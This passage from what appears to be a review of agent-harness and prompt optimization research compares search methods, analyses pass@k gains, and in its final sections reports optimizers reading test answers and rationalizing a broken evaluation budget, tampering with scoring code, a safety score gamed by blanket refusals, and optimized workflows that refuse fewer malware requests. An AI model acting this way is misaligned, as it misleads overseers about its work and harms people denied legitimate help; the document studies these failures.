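- Harness scaling revised a separate harness for each task after every attempt.

The table shows percentages averaged over the three models. Without tests, the agent had to judge its own work. With tests, each method received a pass or fail result for each attempt, and a task counts as solved if any attempt passed.

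| Method | Without tests | With tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt with the seed harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution finished last among the methods with five attempts in both columns. Without tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt with the seed, mainly because GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues also report a wider gap with tests, where harness evolution scored 69.7% and parallel sampling 82.0%. That comparison favours sampling because it uses the success rate of single attempts for the evolved harness, but the chance that at least one of five attempts passes for sampling.

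Sampling makes five attempts at every new task, while a developer can reuse a finished harness with one attempt per task, so a fair test of harness evolution must include new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose one using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. By the earlier calculation, a search with no gain on new tasks never recovers its cost. The test was small, with each task worth almost three points. The search also ran for only five rounds, whereas a typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60 harnesses. The test could have missed a modest improvement, or one that takes longer to find.

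Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a harder test in *BOXBOX*, giving agents four hours to make real software projects run faster without breaking them. They ran harness evolution on 40 projects, used 10 to choose a harness, and tested it on 50 others with three runs each. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna and started from Terminus-KIRA, a simple terminal harness.

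| Method | Speed-up after four hours | Model cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged harness | 1.44× | $23.22 |
| Harness evolution | 1.28× | $24.56 |
| Harness scaling | 1.54× | $12.98 |
| BoxBox | 1.70× | $16.43 |

The evolved harness did worse than the one it started from and cost slightly more to run. Dividing the search cost among the 150 test runs raises the total to at least $33.73 per run, which implies that the search cost about $1,375 or more. The experiment used long tasks with tools and recent models, so easy reasoning questions can't explain the result. But Tan and colleagues adapted their harness evolution method from Wang and colleagues, so the two failures may share a cause in the method. Neither experiment tested Meta-Harness.

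Some evidence does favor harness search. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) describes an optimizer that evolves a family of related harnesses and picks a suitable one for each task. The optimizer had the highest main score on all three of the paper's benchmarks, ahead of Meta-Harness, and neither choosing the best of two or five attempts nor a round of self-refinement consistently helped. The harnesses stayed fixed during testing, but they had already gone through a training phase, and the comparison with extra attempts counts only the work on test tasks. The result therefore shows that extra attempts don't always replace a better harness, but not that the search was worth the resources it used.

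### Revising the harness during a task

Code search did better against simple methods when the optimizer revised the harness for the task at hand. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out an unfamiliar game's rules and goal by playing it. The score compares how many actions an agent needs with how many a human needs. Each agent had 2,000 actions and started from a strong harness for visual games.

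| What the agent may revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only its solution (sequential refinement) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and other harness code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With the same number of actions, the widest edit space produced a gain of about 80% with both models. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and for marking routes they had explored. More than half of the gain with Opus, and nearly three-quarters with GPT-5.6 Terra, came once the agent could also revise skills, tools and code. On five long simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gain was smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference from Terminal-Bench to the games' detailed feedback, unfamiliar rules and room for improvement. They compared these agents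 only with sequential refinement, so parallel sampling might have closed part of the gap.

BoxBox takes this approach further by letting the agent decide when to stop and revise its own harness. A separate program saves the agent's work, loads the new code, and restores the old version if the new one fails. The agents usually revised their harnesses five times in four hours, and the revisions accounted for a median of 2% of the time and 14% of the model cost. The comparison in the table already includes this time and cost, since they come out of the same budget as the task.

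Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of the edit space on 14 of the projects. With full editing, BoxBox reached a speed-up of 1.58×. When they limited each revision to predefined parts of the harness, it reached 1.35× and cost a dollar more per run. A version with full editing but a fixed schedule of revisions reached 1.51×. Fourteen projects is a small sample, but the wider edit space gave better results at a similar or lower cost, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

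A cheap search can also work on text alone. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, cite the Terminal-Bench results and conclude that harness search is worthwhile only if its overhead is small. Their optimizer writes the harness as a prompt that assigns roles to several agents and specifies what they tell each other and in what order they work. In each round, the optimizer runs the task once and a model compares the new result with the previous one. On 30 invented machine-learning research projects, model judges preferred the results to those of the same models at higher reasoning settings, and with Opus 4.8 the method cost up to 60% less than the most intensive setting. The coding agent that reads the prompt can start other agents, so this kind of prompt search can change the number of model calls and needs the same equal-cost comparison as code search.

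## What finished searches changed and which tasks became solvable

An optimizer can raise an agent's average score by making it more reliable at tasks it already solved some of the time, or by enabling it to solve tasks it never solved before. If a developer can check the answers, retrying gives much the same benefit as the first kind of gain but can't replace the second. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls these gains elicitation and expansion, and measures how much of each Meta-Harness produces.

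### Counting the tasks an agent can solve

Their measure is pass@k, the expected share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it, they made *n* attempts at every task, counted the *c* successes, and calculated the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* would include a success:

```
pass@k = average over tasks of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

*C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of draws that contain only failures. Suppose an old and a new harness each make four attempts at three tasks. The old one solves each task once. The new one solves the first task four times, the second twice and the third never. For a task with one success, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so the chance of at least one success in two attempts (*k* = 2) is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

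| Harness | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old (1, 1 and 1 successes) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| New (4, 2 and 0 successes) | 50% | 61% | 67% | 67% |

The new harness is twice as good with one attempt and worse with three or more. The old harness is more useful when tests can pick out the right attempt, as with much software, or when the successful runs will serve as training data. A user who gets a single answer and can't check it is better off with the new one.

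Even a good harness can show a gain that shrinks as *k* grows. If one harness solves a task in half of its attempts and another in all of them, both will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 attempts, so the difference between them disappears. Reversals and tasks that remain unsolved are more informative, though "unsolved" means only that the agent failed in every recorded attempt. An agent that solves a task once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

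### A small model with an optimized harness

Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness for 20 rounds with Claude Opus 5 as the coding agent, adding up to two new harnesses per round. In the first experiment, one harness had to handle the three text classification datasets from the original Meta-Harness experiments. GPT-OSS-20B did the classifying, and the seed harness just put labelled examples into the prompt. For comparison, they also ran the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the seed harness. The figures are percentages of cases, from 64 attempts at each case.

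| Dataset | 20B, seed | 20B, optimized | 120B, seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms, pass@1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Symptoms, pass@64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Law (LawBench), pass@1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Law (LawBench), pass@64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Chemistry, pass@1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Chemistry, pass@64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, where the model names the criminal charges in a case, the small model with the new harness beat the large one by 16 points when each had one attempt. The large model overtook it at 11 attempts and was four points ahead at 64. That lead is four of the 100 test cases, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

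With the new harness, the agent still solved 49 of the 53 LawBench cases that it could solve with the seed, lost four and gained seven others. Solving those 49 more often accounts for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1, so the improvement is mostly elicitation. But the seven new cases add 4.6 points, which means the agent solved them in about two-thirds of its attempts. That rate is too high for lucky guesses, so the harness made these cases solvable in practice.

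On the chemistry data, the optimized harness also solved seven new cases, but they add only 0.19 points. On average, the agent solved these cases in fewer than two of 64 attempts, and a second set of attempts might well yield different ones. Counting newly solved tasks gives the chemistry and LawBench cases equal weight as evidence that more tasks became solvable, although only the seven LawBench cases would help a user.

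Coverage also depends on how much an agent's attempts vary. In this experiment the models ran at temperature 0, so they gave much the same answer to the same prompt. The seed drew new examples for every attempt, so its 64 attempts at a case used 64 different prompts. The optimized harness rebuilt its memory for each attempt and then retrieved the information most relevant to the case, which probably varied less between attempts. When Kim and colleagues made the optimized harness reuse a single memory, it solved 53 LawBench cases in 64 attempts, the same number as the seed, while pass@1 stayed at about 44%. Some of the seed's coverage may therefore come from trying many different examples, which any harness could do.

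Optimization also helped the larger model, but only by making it more reliable. With a harness tuned for it, the model's pass@1 on LawBench rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, while its pass@64 went from 60% to 59%.

### A rule that failed on new data

The optimized harness for the small model has a rule that chooses among several prompt templates based on the number and average length of the possible labels. If there are at least 30 short labels, it picks a template that lists them all and allows several answers separated by semicolons. Allowing several answers suits LawBench, where a case can involve more than one charge.

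Kim and colleagues then applied the harness to three datasets that the search had not used: financial terms, emotions and bank queries. Both the seed and the optimized harness received labelled examples from the new datasets. With 64 attempts, the optimized harness scored 6, 8 and 11 points below the seed. With one attempt, it led slightly on two of the datasets, but those leads disappeared with two attempts. The bank queries have many short labels, so the rule led the harness to use the template with semicolons, although every query has exactly one correct label. For a customer in the United States who needed a new card, the model answered `order_physical_card; country_support`, which counted as wrong because the correct label was `country_support` alone.

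Only a code optimizer could have written this rule. It let one harness handle three different tasks, but it also made the harness fail on a fourth that resembled LawBench only in the number and length of its labels. Anyone who reads the code can find such a rule before deployment. Searching over code doesn't always produce rules this narrow. In Lee and colleagues' own experiments, another harness that Meta-Harness produced did better than the simple baselines on average over nine new datasets.

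### Hard questions and hard tasks

Kim and colleagues' other two benchmarks require an agent to gather information. On HotpotQA, the seed was the multi-step program from the GEPA experiments, running Qwen3-8B, and the comparison used Qwen3-32B. On AppWorld, an agent writes Python to operate simulated apps and reads the results before its next step. The seed was a plain loop around GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, and the comparison used the same model at high effort. Each agent attempted every task 128 times.

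Across all HotpotQA questions, two optimized harnesses with the 8B model beat the 32B model at pass@1, and one of them was still ahead at pass@128. The results were less favourable on the hard questions. The table shows how many hard tasks each agent solved at least once, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Hard tasks | Seed | Optimized (two searches) | Stronger model or higher effort |
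| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 41 | 29 (70.7%) | 29 to 30 (70.7–73.2%) | 32 (78.0%) |
| AppWorld | 63 | 52 (82.5%) | 56 to 58 (88.9–92.1%) | 58 (92.1%) |

On HotpotQA, optimization added at most one hard question. On AppWorld, it added four to six tasks, more than a third of those the seed had never solved, and the better harness matched the model at high reasoning effort. A developer could have had that result without a search by raising the reasoning effort setting, though the extra reasoning makes every task more expensive. These counts are small, and the gap of two or three questions between the optimized 8B agents and the 32B model on HotpotQA is weak evidence of a general limit.

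Further searches gave similar results, however. All 40 harnesses from one HotpotQA search fell short of the 32B model on hard questions, regardless of the number of attempts. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions in the training data. This raised pass@1 on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32B model's 59.5%, but the number of hard questions the agent solved at least once stayed at 30 of 41.

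The search might have done better with a different selection rule. It selected the harness with the best average score, but some of the other 40 harnesses covered more hard questions. GEPA keeps every candidate that is best on at least one question, which would retain more of these harnesses, but it also returns the candidate with the best average at the end.

The choice of model also matters, but a larger model doesn't always have wider coverage. On HotpotQA questions of every difficulty, GPT-OSS-20B in an optimized harness reached 89.0% in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B in the seed harness.

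Scoring rules can make a change in answer format look like a gain in ability. The usual HotpotQA rule requires an answer to match the reference exactly, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" is wrong if the reference is "Marcy Playground". Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B under this rule because it tended to answer in full sentences. Kim and colleagues therefore accepted any answer that contained the reference and that a model judged correct, and the larger model then scored higher. Under exact matching, an optimizer could have gained many points just by telling the model not to answer in full sentences.

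### A document the seed never found

One HotpotQA question requires the article on George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. After its first search, the seed searched again with essentially the original question. It never found the article in 128 attempts, and reported that the passages it retrieved didn't mention the film's producer. The optimized harness used its second search to look up the name found in the first. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

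This is as clear a case of expansion as any in the experiments. The original fault was the same as in the failed *Jaws* run, where the second query repeated the first. Prompt search could very probably have corrected it, because the model writes the second query in this program and a prompt can change what it writes. The number of searches didn't have to change, since Kim and colleagues limited the optimized harnesses to the same two searches, four model calls and seven passages per search as the seed.

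The optimized prompt that Agrawal and colleagues publish for this step adds a rule against paraphrasing the original question, which was the seed's mistake with George Litto. This makes a prompt-only correction even more plausible. The evaluation directly helped GEPA find the rule by listing, after each search, the relevant documents that the agent had still not retrieved.

Nobody has run GEPA's prompt 128 times on the George Litto question, so the only evidence for the comparison is the wording of the prompt and GEPA's large average gain on HotpotQA. But the example shows that a prompt can make an unsolvable question solvable without code search if the text the model writes determines what information the agent gets.

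Only a change to the program could provide more searches, but they helped little here. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with limits of 12 searches, 12 model calls and 20 passages per search. Averaged over three optimization runs, pass@1 was 73.4%, compared with 72.5% under the tighter limits, and pass@128 was 87.2%, compared with 87.8%. HotpotQA questions can usually be answered from two articles, so a third search helps less than it would on the question about the river in Spielberg's birthplace.

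### What optimizers edit when they may edit everything

Pass@k shows which tasks an agent became able to solve, but not which edits were responsible. For HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues recorded the edits in 111 searches in which a coding agent could rewrite the whole harness. In 80 of these searches, the optimizer was one of five models. Each model ran both in OpenCode, a coding agent that works with any model, and in its developer's own coding agent, with two searches per task. The other 31 searches tested earlier models and two other coding agents. The optimizer could run the target agent on every development case four times in total, and on every validation case four times in total.

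The table shows how many of the 20 main searches on each task made each kind of edit at least once. In OfficeQA, agents answer questions about documents, and in BrowseComp-Plus, they do research in a fixed collection.

| Kind of edit | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 19 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Control loop | 19 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Limit on turns | 17 | 15 | 18 | 11 |
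| Code of the tools | 7 | 16 | 10 | 18 |
| Management of the model's context | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Retrieval | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Nearly every search changed both the prompt and the control loop, and three-quarters changed the limit on turns. In VeRO's edit log, more than half of the changes the coding agents attempted were to the prompt. These results are compatible because VeRO's log counts every step of a search, while the first count includes each type of edit at most once per search. If an optimizer rewrote the prompt ten times and changed the turn limit once, VeRO's log would show ten prompt changes and one turn-limit change, while the first count would include one of each.

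GAIA's seed is a stub that doesn't work, so the optimizer had to build an agent, and it wrote tools in 18 of the 20 searches. OfficeQA's seed already had three working tools, and only seven searches changed those tools' code.

Even when these edits produce large gains, the optimizer may not have invented anything. Ursekar and colleagues also ran five existing agent harnesses on the same test cases with the same target models. The third column below shows the highest average gain of any optimizer, converted into a test score.

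| Task | Seed | Best optimizer | Best existing harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OfficeQA | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 51% |

On three tasks, the best optimizer scored about the same as the best existing harness. On Terminal-Bench, the best optimizer, Claude Opus 5 running in OpenCode, finished 15 points behind the best existing harness, which was OpenCode itself. Opus was running inside a well-designed agent, but it started its search from a simple seed and didn't get close to that design within its budget. A developer with a weak harness might therefore do better to start from an established one than to run a search.

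The quality of the optimizer's model also made a large difference. On OfficeQA, average normalized gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.63, although every optimizer had the same edit space and evaluation budget. Across all tasks, replacing the model changed the gain by an average of 0.142, compared with 0.079 for replacing the coding agent it ran in. The OfficeQA gain rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases. It improved less steadily over the Claude Opus releases, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. Poor results for code search with 2024 models may therefore be weak evidence of what a current model would achieve with the same freedom.

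### Does trying more kinds of edit help?

Ursekar and colleagues listed eight kinds of edit before looking at three of the four tasks: the prompt, context management, step limits, retries and timeouts, tool descriptions, answer extraction, retrieval, and reasoning effort. On every task, optimizers that tried more of the eight tended to gain more, with rank correlations from 0.34 to 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings). No other measure of search behaviour they examined correlated positively with gains on all four tasks.

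Prompt search could make only one or two of the eight kinds of edit, but the correlation does not show that a wider edit space causes larger gains, because every optimizer in the experiment had the same permissions. It compares optimizers that chose to try many kinds of edit with others that chose to try few, and these optimizers also differed in ability. On OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 tried all eight kinds and had gains of about 0.6, while GPT-5.6 Terra tried about half and had gains of about 0.1. Opus may be better at improving agents, and a better optimizer may both try more kinds of edit and make each kind better.

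The published results allow a rough test of this explanation because each model ran in two coding agents. If breadth caused the gains, a model should gain more in whichever coding agent led it to try more kinds of edit. Breadth differed between the two coding agents in 16 of the 20 pairings of model and task, and the broader search had the larger gain in only 6 of those 16. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, and the coding agents differ in other ways. Still, the association between breadth and gain seems to disappear when the model is the same, as it would if the model's ability caused both.

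Ursekar and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Optimizers that tried more kinds of edit also changed more code overall, so the effect of trying more kinds can't be separated from the effect of changing more code. Optimizers also don't always keep the edits they try. One tried six of the eight kinds, made seven edits, and then submitted the original seed.

The measure also seems to miss some edits. On GAIA, it recorded none of the eight kinds of edit for optimizers running in a coding agent called mini-swe-agent, yet those optimizers turned a seed agent that scored zero into agents with average scores of 16% to 36%. A direct test would randomly assign which kinds of edit are allowed and keep the model the same. VeRO's comparison of full and restricted editing is closer to such a test than any correlation is.

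### Reading the traces

In the same records, optimizers that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.64. This seems to contradict Meta-Harness, where removing the full records of runs lowered the median harness's score from 50.0% to 34.6%.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. The Meta-Harness experiment changed what one optimizer could read, so it tests whether the records were useful to that optimizer. In HarnessOpt-Bench, every optimizer had access to records of development runs, but optimizers requested detailed parts of a trace in only 7 of the 111 searches, 16 times in all. The reading associated with lower gains was mostly of short summaries of how the agent had scored on each case.

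More of this reading may go with lower gains simply because an optimizer whose edits keep failing has more failures to look into. The measure is also a share of all actions, so an optimizer that mostly writes and tests code will have a low reading share even if it reads as much as the others.

The tasks may also differ. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the score summaries were enough to locate most failures in their tasks, so the full traces would not have been worth the space they take up in the optimizer's context. It is equally possible that the optimizers would have done better if they had read the traces. The correlation can't settle this, because testing it requires an experiment in which some optimizers actually use the traces.

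In most of the searches, the submitted harness scored lower on the test set than the optimizer's best validation score. Selection error would produce this pattern, particularly with small validation sets. On Terminal-Bench, the score from one pass over the 36 validation tasks has a chance error of about seven points for an agent as weak as the seed. The test cases may also have been harder, and Ursekar and colleagues don't claim to know how much each cause contributed.

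### Structure and prompts in 28,568 workflows

An optimizer normally keeps only its best program. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept every program from 1,701 AFlow searches to find out which features go with high scores. They replaced AFlow's operators with six ways to arrange model calls, such as a debate, a chain of calls, and a shared document to which each agent adds in turn. GPT-5.4 wrote the workflows, and smaller GPT-5.4 models ran them without tools on logic puzzles with exact solutions. After the researchers removed broken programs and four puzzles that no workflow could solve, 28,568 workflows remained.

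AFlow stores the arrangement of the calls and the text of the prompts in separate files, which made them easy to analyse separately. A coding agent repeatedly proposed features to extract, such as the first operator or the average prompt length, and fitted a statistical model to predict a workflow's score. The model explained 52% of the variance in scores on validation searches using features of the arrangement alone, and 64% when features of the prompts were added.

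These percentages don't measure the effect of topology alone, because the statistical model also received each puzzle's type and difficulty, and some puzzles are much easier than others. The published averages and standard deviations imply that differences among the 26 puzzles account for about half of the variance in all the scores. If the 52% covers all the puzzles together, topology may have contributed very little to it. Cadet and colleagues calculated the figure both over all puzzles and as an average within puzzles during their searches, but they don't make clear which version the 52% is. Both percentages are also probably a little high, because the coding agent tried to maximize these validation figures over 300 trials.

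Comparisons within each puzzle avoid the first problem. Cadet and colleagues made these comparisons on searches they had set aside, for up to 13 puzzles whose scores were reasonably predictable. The figures are median differences in the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Feature of the workflow | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Begins with independent attempts that one call then combines | −4.5 |
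| Uses a shared document | +13.5 |
| Has longer prompts than the median | +11.8 |
| Has more placeholders in its prompts than the median | +5.9 |

Longer prompts were associated with almost as large a difference as the best choice of structure. This agrees with the MASS experiments, in which tuned prompts added at least as much as voting did. But nobody assigned these features at random, and Cadet and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length may not be the cause. AFlow keeps adding to its best workflows, so long prompts are probably more common late in a search, when other things have improved too. Cadet and colleagues hid the round number from the coding agent because it predicted the score. The statistical model therefore can't use the round number directly, but prompt length may still act as a stand-in for it.

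Workflows that used a shared document cost $0.25 per set of 20 puzzles on average, about twice as much as those without one, so some of their 13.5-point advantage may come from extra computation rather than from the document itself.

Placeholders are hard to classify as either prompt or code. A placeholder such as `{worker_outputs}` marks where the program inserts the other agents' answers. Adding one to a prompt changes what information reaches the model, which in many harnesses would require editing the program. Some of the 12 percentage points of variance that the prompt features added may therefore reflect what information the model received rather than the prompt's wording.

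The four excluded puzzles, which all involve sliding tiles into order, are the clearest example of tasks that remained unsolved. AFlow produced 4,421 working programs for them, with different prompts and arrangements of calls, and none solved a single instance. An ordinary search algorithm solves the smallest version in moments, so a code interpreter would probably have helped more than any of the prompts or arrangements AFlow tried.

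## Unwanted ways to raise the score, and limits on what may be edited

An optimizer keeps changes that raise the score, even if they don't make the agent better at its task. A developer may want an agent that finds documents more reliably, but storing a copy of the test answers would raise the score more. A search can also damage qualities that the score doesn't measure, such as the agent's refusal to help with harmful requests. How far such changes can go depends on the edit space and the computing environment where the agent runs.

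### What each edit space adds to an agent's powers

Code search can give an agent new abilities. In the example agent, an optimizer could write a function that downloads a public copy of HotPotQA and looks up each answer. It could also write code that sends the retrieved passages to an outside service or calls the model a hundred times per question. If the agent runs in the same process as the scoring function, a few lines of code could replace that function with one that always returns full marks.

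New tools can also introduce unintended security faults. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had agents write a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then gave them a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive that overwrites system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experimenters built each pair around a known type of fault, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But a benchmark with only harmless archives would not reveal this kind of fault in an unpacking tool.

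Prompt search can't add a download or a new tool to the example agent, but it can misuse what the agent already has. `ANSWER_PROMPT` could state that the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati, which raises the score if that question is in the validation set and helps with almost no other question. If a model grades the answers, the prompt could tell the agent to begin each one by claiming that experts have confirmed it. HarnessOpt-Bench (Ursekar et al.) cites evidence that text addressed to the grading model can game agent benchmarks.

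A prompt can also direct existing tools to harmful use. If a customer-service agent can issue refunds and is scored by customer ratings, a prompt that encourages refunds would raise its score at the company's expense. Shao and colleagues tested a similar effect by giving seven models written records of an agent's actions in earlier cases and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied actions that had earned good feedback but worked against the user or the business. Without the records, no model did. The researchers wrote these records, so the figure doesn't predict how often an optimizer would produce such text, but it shows that text alone can lead a model to act this way.

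The table compares the edit spaces for an agent without a code interpreter, which would let prompt search reach much more.

| Unwanted change | Prompt search | Fixed blocks with fixed wording | Code search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store answers to known questions | In the prompt | No | In the prompt or the program |
| Influence a model that grades | Through the wording of answers | Hardly | Through the wording or the program |
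| Use more computation | Through longer replies and existing loops | By adding blocks | Up to any limit outside the agent |
| Reach new files, websites or tools | No | Only if a block does so | Whatever the environment permits |
| Change scores or records | No | No | If the program can write to them |

### A search with rules but no barriers

Most developers tell the optimizer not to cheat. To test how well this works, Ursekar and colleagues ran one search without VeRO's usual controls. The optimizer, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, had to improve an agent for GPQA. They told it to run at most eight evaluations on the training questions and not to look at the test questions, but nothing enforced either rule. GPT-5.4 then checked all 258 of the optimizer's messages for violations.

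It flagged ten messages, four of which concerned test data. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the optimizer printed a complete test question with its correct answer to check the structure of the dataset. It later printed others. The other six messages concerned a single budget overrun. The optimizer had run ten training evaluations when the limit was eight. It counted them as nine because one version appeared twice, and argued that this was within the limit if the repeated version counted as "shared".

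The ten flags therefore cover fewer than ten separate incidents, and GPT-5.4 found no stored answers or changes to the scoring code. The written rules did not keep test answers away from the optimizer, but there is no evidence that the optimizer used them to raise the score.

The instructions were also inconsistent, restricting evaluation to training and validation questions but telling the optimizer to measure the agent on the test set at the start and end. After testing one new version on the test set, the optimizer decided to test another to see whether it scored higher. GPT-5.4's rules allowed this, although choosing between versions by their test scores causes the selection error that a separate test set is meant to prevent.

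In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw an agent raise its score on a test for a fault without fixing it.

### Tampering in published searches

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for harness tampering in the published records of five systems. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks a rule about how the system should run, score, select or record its agents. In their opening example, two lines among many harmless ones overwrite an agent's accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. GPT-5.6 Luna read the changes from every iteration and flagged suspected tampering. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its workspace rather than its harness.

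| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still in the final best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not known |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These figures can include accidental bugs as well as cheating, because the definition of tampering ignores both the model's intent and whether the edit raised the score. For instance, nearly half of AFlow's findings concerned provenance, which includes crediting a result to the wrong version of an agent.

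Some findings are also false alarms. To test the auditors, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real changes. One edit in each pair broke a rule, and the other served the same apparent purpose at the same place without breaking it. Luna detected 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts. If it flags all harmless edits independently at that rate, an iteration with three of them has an 18% chance of a false alarm, which is about AFlow's entire rate. False alarms alone would produce the rate for ADAS only if each iteration had nearly 30 harmless edits. The planted harmless edits resembled tampering, so ordinary ones probably cause fewer false alarms. A hand check covered only a sample of Luna's output.

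AFlow has the narrowest edit space of the four agent-design systems and the lowest rate of audit findings. Hyperagents, which can also rewrite its own improvement procedure, had 59% of its findings in code that evaluates agents. Both results are consistent with wider edit spaces allowing more tampering. But systems that change more code per iteration also give the auditor more chances to flag something, so the audit can't separate the two explanations.

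In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits that Luna flagged in the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. A reviewer who reads only the latest change would miss them.

### Refusals after optimization

An optimizer can weaken safe behaviour without exploiting the score. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model in the workflows. They then tested the initial workflow and the best one on requests for harmful software from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The initial workflow, a single model call, refused 36.3% of the requests, while the best one refused 5.6%. The share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

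The new workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers independently and used another model call to select one. In the example that Shao and colleagues examined, this call selected a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages, because the working program was more complete. Selecting the most complete program is appropriate for programming exercises but harmful when the program is malware.

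A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If each of three independent attempts has a 36.3% chance of refusing, and the last call always prefers an answer to a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

```
0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048
```

This is close to the measured 5.6%. But the experimenters used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated attempts at the same request usually have the same outcome, so changes to the prompt wording may also have contributed. A developer who added the same selection step by hand might see a similar loss. When Shao and colleagues instructed the selecting call to pay attention to safety, refusals rose only to 13.1%.

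Changing only the text in an agent's context can also weaken its refusals, so an agent may be less safe than the model it uses. In another experiment, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, compared with 99.4% without them. Adding an instruction to treat the notes as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. This is only indirect evidence about prompt search, because the agent accumulated the notes as memory, whereas a prompt optimizer selects text by its score.

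### Safety as part of the score

One response is to reward safe behaviour during the search. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) extended the ADAS approach to score agents both on a task such as GPQA and on how safely they answered adversarial requests. A model graded safety using yes-or-no questions about each answer. The search grouped agents with similar code and kept each group's Pareto frontier on the two scores. It ran for 20 generations, with ten new agents in each.

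The safest agent from the GPQA search exploited the safety score. It scored 95.2%, partly by replying "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to questions outside its own subject. Rosser and Foerster detected this with TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions they used to measure helpfulness.

| Agent | GPQA | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best seed on each measure | 32.4 | 40.8 | 87.2 |
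| Highest safety score | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| Best balance of all three measures | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

AgentBreeder is a code search, but one sentence in a prompt would produce the same blanket refusal, so prompt search could find it too.

The reported average improvement in safety is 79.4% relative to the best seed. Most of it comes from searches on two other benchmarks, where the chosen agents scored 84% to 86% for safety. On GPQA, the agent that stayed helpful gained only eight points. Greater safety also came with lower capability on DROP, the reading test, where the chosen agent scored 62.0, below six of the seven seeds. The abstract, however, says that the method maintained or improved capability.

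When Rosser and Foerster optimized for the task alone, safety rose slightly, unlike in the AFlow experiment. The models and safety tests differed, and the AFlow result comes from one finished workflow, so the two results don't show whether optimizing for the task generally raises or lowers safety. An agent's structure can evidently do either. Among AgentBreeder's hand-designed seeds, self-consistency scored 22.8% for safety, while an agent that first asks for general principles scored 40.8%.

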